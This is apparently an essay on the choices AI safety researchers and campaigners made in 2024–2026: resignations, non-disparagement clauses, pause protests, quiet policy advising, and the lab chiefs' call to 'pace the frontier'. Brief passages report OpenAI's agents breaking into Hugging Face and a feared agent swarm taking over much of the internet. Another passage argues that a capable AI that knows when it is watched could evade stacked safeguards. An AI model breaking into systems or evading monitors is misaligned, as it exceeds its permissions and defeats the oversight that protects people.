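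Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox exposed the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former staff from the promise. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, but one of its co-founders said that July that it would not enforce them against former staff who raised safety concerns.

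In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the labs to stop forbidding criticism about risk. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The group argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies. The silence these agreements imposed was a stronger form of concealment than Nanda's podcast etiquette, because it could continue after someone had left and had no influence inside to protect.

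Kokotajlo continued to influence the debate after resigning from OpenAI. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario "AI 2027". In 2025 Soares cited him as evidence that resigning on principle makes it easier for others to speak out.

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and announced his resignation on 7 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and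 so had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that he was leaving the industry altogether.

Two days later his post had more than 115 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and attributed the difference in attention to the post's reach and the political moment. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face only that July. An employee considering resigning in protest can't count on the same attention, and can resign only once.

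Joe Benton gave up less access when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, which soon afterwards obtained employee-like access to Anthropic for one of its teams. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that even holding progress at its current speed could be a win. He thought the technical means could be built, but that companies lacked legal protection, since agreeing to restrain themselves together might break antitrust law. He was also pessimistic about finding the political will while the public could not see what was happening inside the labs. He wanted to help make it visible, and a company's employee can't assess it independently. This reason for leaving is narrower than Coxon's and would apply even to someone who thought Anthropic was the most careful lab.

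Evan Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager and led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed at the company. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here", put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

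There seem to be no reports that Anthropic penalised Hubinger or Marks afterwards. That counts against the view that staying in a lab always requires silence, and it fits Soares's guess in 2025 that Nanda could speak freely at Anthropic, because Hubinger apparently did. But Anthropic was an easy place to say such things that September, when its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Hubinger and Marks were also describing a danger, not demanding that their employer stop. And outsiders could not see whether a senior manager had started to listen a little less, which was the loss Nanda feared most.

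### Bengio's call to leave

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to resign too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He conceded there were real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public to do good. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that a company or country must win the race because the others are worse, since he thought none of them was prepared to build AI safely.

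In his appeal, Bengio drew on his own past. For years he had told himself that the risks were remote and that others would fix them, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He heard something similar in Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept working. The appeal was also partly recruitment for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, and he wrote that it lacked time and people. This does not make the appeal wrong, but an employee whose skills LawZero cannot use has less reason to accept it.

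Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose 5% estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. He said that he now put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits, that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser civilisation would proceed far more cautiously. He joined because he thought the work could do good while the race went on, and he did not see taking the job as endorsing the company. When he signed "Pacing the Frontier", he linked to an essay he had published that March on restraining AI development for safety.

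Carlsmith is thus close to the employee Bagiński and Buteau had hoped for, someone who works at a lab and openly says he would rather see all the labs restrained. He and Bengio differ mainly in the question they asked, rather than in their view of the danger. Bengio looked at what the labs' safety staff had achieved together and found that the race had not slowed, while Carlsmith asked what one more person could change. Both could be right, since a safety team may improve a model's behaviour without affecting how soon the next one arrives. But if respected safety researchers make the race look acceptable by working at the labs, each of them contributes a little to a harm they would not notice in their own work.

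Bengio's appeal seems to have drawn no detailed public reply from the people he addressed, though safety researchers argued over the same choice elsewhere that year. Some thought that safety work at labs had mostly hidden bad behaviour in released models, and that if researchers had refused to patch it, customers would have lost confidence and development would have slowed. Others replied that the companies would have hired less scrupulous people to do the patching. A member of OpenAI's alignment team distrusted any plan to make things worse now in order to make them better later, and said that safety staff there did not feel powerless. The right choice may depend on the job. Keeping secure records of what AI agents do, or pressing for outside access, helps even if the lab is reckless, but training a model to look well behaved may not.

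Mowshowitz expected AI employees to lose their leverage over time. One participant in the argument over quitting thought threats to leave would be worthless within 3 to 24 months, because the labs would no longer need more staff. Another suggested that safety researchers should first threaten to leave together unless their company took strong steps towards an international agreement. They would keep their access if the company agreed, but they would have to be willing to lose it.

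## Public campaigns for a pause and the company chiefs' call to slow down

Campaigners outside the labs don't have jobs there to lose. The usual fear is that they reduce other people's access, because protests at a lab might make its managers warier of everyone who worries about AI. In 2023 Holly Elmore, who came to AI from animal welfare and became executive director of PauseAI US, argued that public pressure was more likely to help the people inside.

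### Elmore's case for protest

Elmore thought the AI safety field was using only half of the tactics open to it. In her view, only private persuasion could work while most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction, but the field kept relying on it after ChatGPT had changed public opinion. In an August 2023 poll, 82% of American adults wanted AI development to go slowly and deliberately. Elmore wanted public pressure to supplement the field's private efforts, which she considered already strong. She gave the example of ARC, a research group whose evaluations team later became METR. She wrote that with enough public pressure on the labs, ARC would worry less about losing access to their models, and the companies might even beg it to evaluate them.

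By late 2026 METR was close to that position. Huamani reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They did so amid intense public alarm. Elmore was right about the direction of change, although protest was not the only cause of the alarm.

Elmore took her model from animal advocacy. The Humane League campaigns against the meat producer Tyson Foods, while another charity, the Good Food Institute, praises Tyson for investing in meat grown without animals. A more radical group, Direct Action Everywhere, might break into factory farms at night to film conditions and remove animals. In Elmore's experience, radical vegans if anything made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get a hearing. The comparison is weaker for METR, which cannot assess a lab without the lab's unpublished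 data, whereas an animal charity can do its work without Tyson's. Elmore granted that when the AI safety community was very small, people may well have blamed all of it for what one member did.

PauseAI demands a global halt to frontier development until it is safe to proceed. Elmore liked the word "pause" because voters understand it immediately, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything and "align AI" needs a long explanation. A pause would also require companies to prove that their systems are safe, rather than leaving others to prove that they are dangerous. PauseAI organises protests, encourages people to lobby their representatives, and forbids its members to do anything illegal. Elmore worried most about party politics. If Donald Trump endorsed a pause, she wrote, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight.

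She later went further and said that nobody should work for the labs, because the labs change the people who join them. One commenter took no side on that advice but thought two of the ideas behind it deserved attention. The first was that people underestimate how much money and prestige distort their judgement. The second was that people overestimate how much they influence colleagues compared with how much colleagues influence them. Nearly everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone in a group. For those who join anyway, the commenter suggested living well below a lab salary, keeping friends outside the company, checking regularly for signs of drift, and announcing in advance what would make them leave. Another commenter called Elmore's advice overstated at best and probably harmful.

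The announcement is the most useful of these safeguards because outsiders can see whether the person keeps to it. Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the danger is some evidence that people can work at a lab for years without softening their beliefs, though Elmore could fairly reply that Hubinger still works there.

### The case for working quietly

Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, argued in September 2025 against building a mass movement at all. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his two main worries: that protest risks associating sober organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters", and that a popular movement would probably muddy the policy debate with simplistic or unworkable proposals. The second worry resembles Shlegeris's complaint that radicals drift towards slogans. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expected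 passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem to overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave data centres' water use as an example of a subject on which the two sides struggle to agree.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, thought technical and policy people underestimated the public's ability to understand hard subjects. She was more sympathetic to the fear that public involvement would polarise the issue.

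A 2026 post by a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, described a quiet alternative to public campaigns. About 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. The co-founder had begun with what he called the bazooka, arriving at a ministry with urgent talking points and delivering them regardless of what the official needed. He found it worked better to be a useful assistant who sends a short note on whatever is puzzling the official that month. Months later, the official may call with a question closer to the adviser's real concern. Through work like this, CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and thresholds for severe risk to an international reporting framework for AI companies.

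The best approach depends partly on the country. In Britain, backbench members of parliament can push a government into action, so briefing a hundred of them makes sense. In France, the author would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive who decide AI policy. Because there are so few of them, one bad meeting can do lasting damage.

A colleague objected that outside pressure might have created the conditions that let insiders push at all. The author partly agreed, writing that English-language press coverage of AI risk had made access easier in many cases, though someone still had to use it. He also took seriously the criticism that when officials adopt an adviser's wording, it may only show that they already found the wording acceptable. A reader added that outsiders can't criticise a bad private memo because they never see it, and that an adviser who wants to stay trusted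 has a reason not to raise anything disturbing.

Quiet victories can also be short-lived. Transformer's list includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded, and parts of the EU's AI Act, which the EU was preparing to weaken and delay. A movement with voter support might have made both reversals politically harder, but Leicht would answer that it might also have made AI a partisan issue sooner.

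The CeSIA author suspected that the tactical disagreement stems from a technical one. Insiders are happy to add one imperfect safeguard after another. If five safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten and fail independently, all five will miss only one act in 100,000. But a capable AI system that knows when people are watching it might get past all five in the same way, in which case the other four add almost nothing to the first. Someone who expects failures of that kind has little reason to welcome one more government reporting requirement.

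### The radical flank, for better and worse

Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's confrontational members affect its moderate ones. Rogers told Transformer that the effect can help by drawing attention to a subject so that "all boats rise". It can also do harm, particularly when people turn violent and the whole movement feels tarnished.

Her example of the helpful kind was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the blockades, and the group declared that they had failed. Social Change Lab's research still credited them with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups gained ground and government policy changed. But energy prices were soaring at the time, which would have made insulation a more popular subject even without the blockades.

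A study of another British group, Just Stop Oil, offers firmer evidence. Markus Ostarek, Rogers and two colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the group disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022, and published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, and to support it more. The whole country had heard about the protests, so the researchers had no unexposed group to compare with. The study also measured public opinion of a charity, whereas a safety researcher who needs access to unreleased models depends on the opinion of a few executives.

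Nobody seems to have run a similar study of AI protests. In 2025 Social Change Lab published a report on AI and social movements, concluding that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It argued that movements may suit a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably, and could press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants. That argument is a reason to expect AI protests to work, but it doesn't measure their effects.

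### Hunger strikes, a lockdown and subpoenas

AI protests were usually small. Elmore said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India tried hunger strikes, aimed at the labs rather than at governments. One was Michael Trazzi, who had interviewed Grace in 2022. He spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he had decided that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs did too.

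The following January, Hassabis told an audience at Davos that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. But he had been saying such things since before Scott Alexander's 2022 post, so the remark is poor evidence that the strike had influenced him.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. The incident supported Leicht's point about association, since journalists were soon asking what it meant for the whole movement. Any effect on access is harder to find. OpenAI still shared its most capable internal models with METR for the risk exercise that began in February 2026.

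There is better evidence of a lab making life difficult for critics who used ordinary political methods. In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the small advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home at dinner time. OpenAI sought his private messages about SB 53, a California law on transparency at frontier labs that Encode had supported. OpenAI also demanded records from Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, showing whom his group had talked to about the company's restructuring plan. He said insurers then refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

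OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk at the time. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. His explanation accounts for the question about Encode's money much better than for the request for messages about a state law. It also fits the Midas Project less well, because that group had filed no such brief. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. He kept a senior post at OpenAI.

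None of this involved withdrawing access, because these groups had little access to lose. The subpoenas took up their time and left them with legal fees. Encode had been asking for transparency, a much milder request than a pause, but even a mild request can still draw a harsh response when it threatens something the company wants.

Company money has entered elections as well. Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million, launched in August 2025 to back candidates who favour the industry and oppose those who don't. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped fund it.

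### The chiefs call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the same day, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. He specified that pacing did not mean halting training.

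He also explained why he had not supported the pause that a well-known open letter asked for in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that an extra year or two in 2026 could greatly reduce the danger. A campaigner might answer that a political agreement takes years to build, which was one of Elmore's reasons for starting early.

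Trump rejected a slowdown within days because he feared losing ground to China. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by October *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) was describing AI leaders as a growing political liability in Washington. It seems that asking for restraint can reduce influence with a government as well as with a lab.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, added that a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

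Anthropic had already taken some steps alone. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, which gives some idea of how much restraint a company will accept while its rivals are free to carry on.

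### Pacing or freezing

On 20 October, between the two essays, protesters in 50 American cities and college campuses made a stronger demand, calling for a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for it, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). About two dozen people came to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched in August.

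Amodei wants development to continue under supervision, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development wasn't possible. The protesters wanted development to stop first and the rules to follow. They also had more complaints. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* accuses the companies of destroying jobs, stealing work and wrecking the climate, as well as risking everyone's lives. One sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", the same subject Nguyen had used as his example a year earlier.

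By raising many grievances, the campaign drew allies such as the Women's March and National Nurses United, which a campaign about extinction alone would have struggled to attract. The range of grievances also makes the freeze harder to define, because a lab could prove its models safe and still face objections to its water use.

Asking the labs to pace development no longer sets a person against them in the way it did in 2022. Irreplaceable printed warnings from Amodei and Altman on its walkout page. It also quoted the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who had written two days before Amodei's first essay that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". An employee who repeats what the chief executive has published takes little risk. Asking for a freeze still challenges company policy, although VandeHei and Allen wrote that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models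 entirely.

The chiefs' proposals also differ from one another. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Brockman, who had funded Leading the Future, and Altman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, and wait if they could not. This is closer to Elmore's burden of proof than OpenAI's critics could have expected when the subpoenas went out.

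### What moved the chiefs

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind and did not cite public pressure. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and he feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

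The timing fits this account fairly well. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was about three weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his protest cannot have caused the delay. Before the September call, the CeSIA author already thought that events involving AI systems had done more to alert policymakers than any open letter.

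Employees can also claim some credit for the chiefs' call to slow down. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the staff letter and linked to it. Axios reported that the day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI down. But Amodei had signed the letter himself, and OpenAI had helped with its wording, so it may reflect what the chiefs already thought as much as it changed their minds. Coxon's resignation came less than a week before Amodei's essay and could have affected when he published it. By then Anthropic had staff who were openly frightened, and if Amodei wanted to keep them, he had a reason to speak out that he didn't need to mention.

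The case that campaigners influenced the call is weaker and more indirect. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) included a photograph of a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco that July, but the timing of the march doesn't show that it led to the call. Public feeling may have influenced the companies through Congress. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, and a company facing such a bill has good reason to propose something milder.

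EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, made that argument among others. It suggested that a slowdown might delay the Sanders bill, keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up, and give the labs a respectable excuse for a plateau in their models. The first two suggestions remain plausible, but the last now looks less likely, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

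David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, while the many firms that build small custom models cannot. The worry extended beyond Trump's allies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation and thought Trump foolish to reject it, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

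Sacks's objection depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei proposed it for frontier companies, and a law that exempted everyone else would spare most of the firms Sacks had in mind. Safety advocates answer that small models anyone can download and alter carry their own risks. Two other parts of the plan also weigh against the objection. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. A firm that wanted only protection from its rivals and critics would be unlikely to ask for either.

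Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on both points. But he complained that by staying at or near the front, which Anthropic hopes will let it lead other labs towards safer practices, the company also pushes them to build superintelligence faster.
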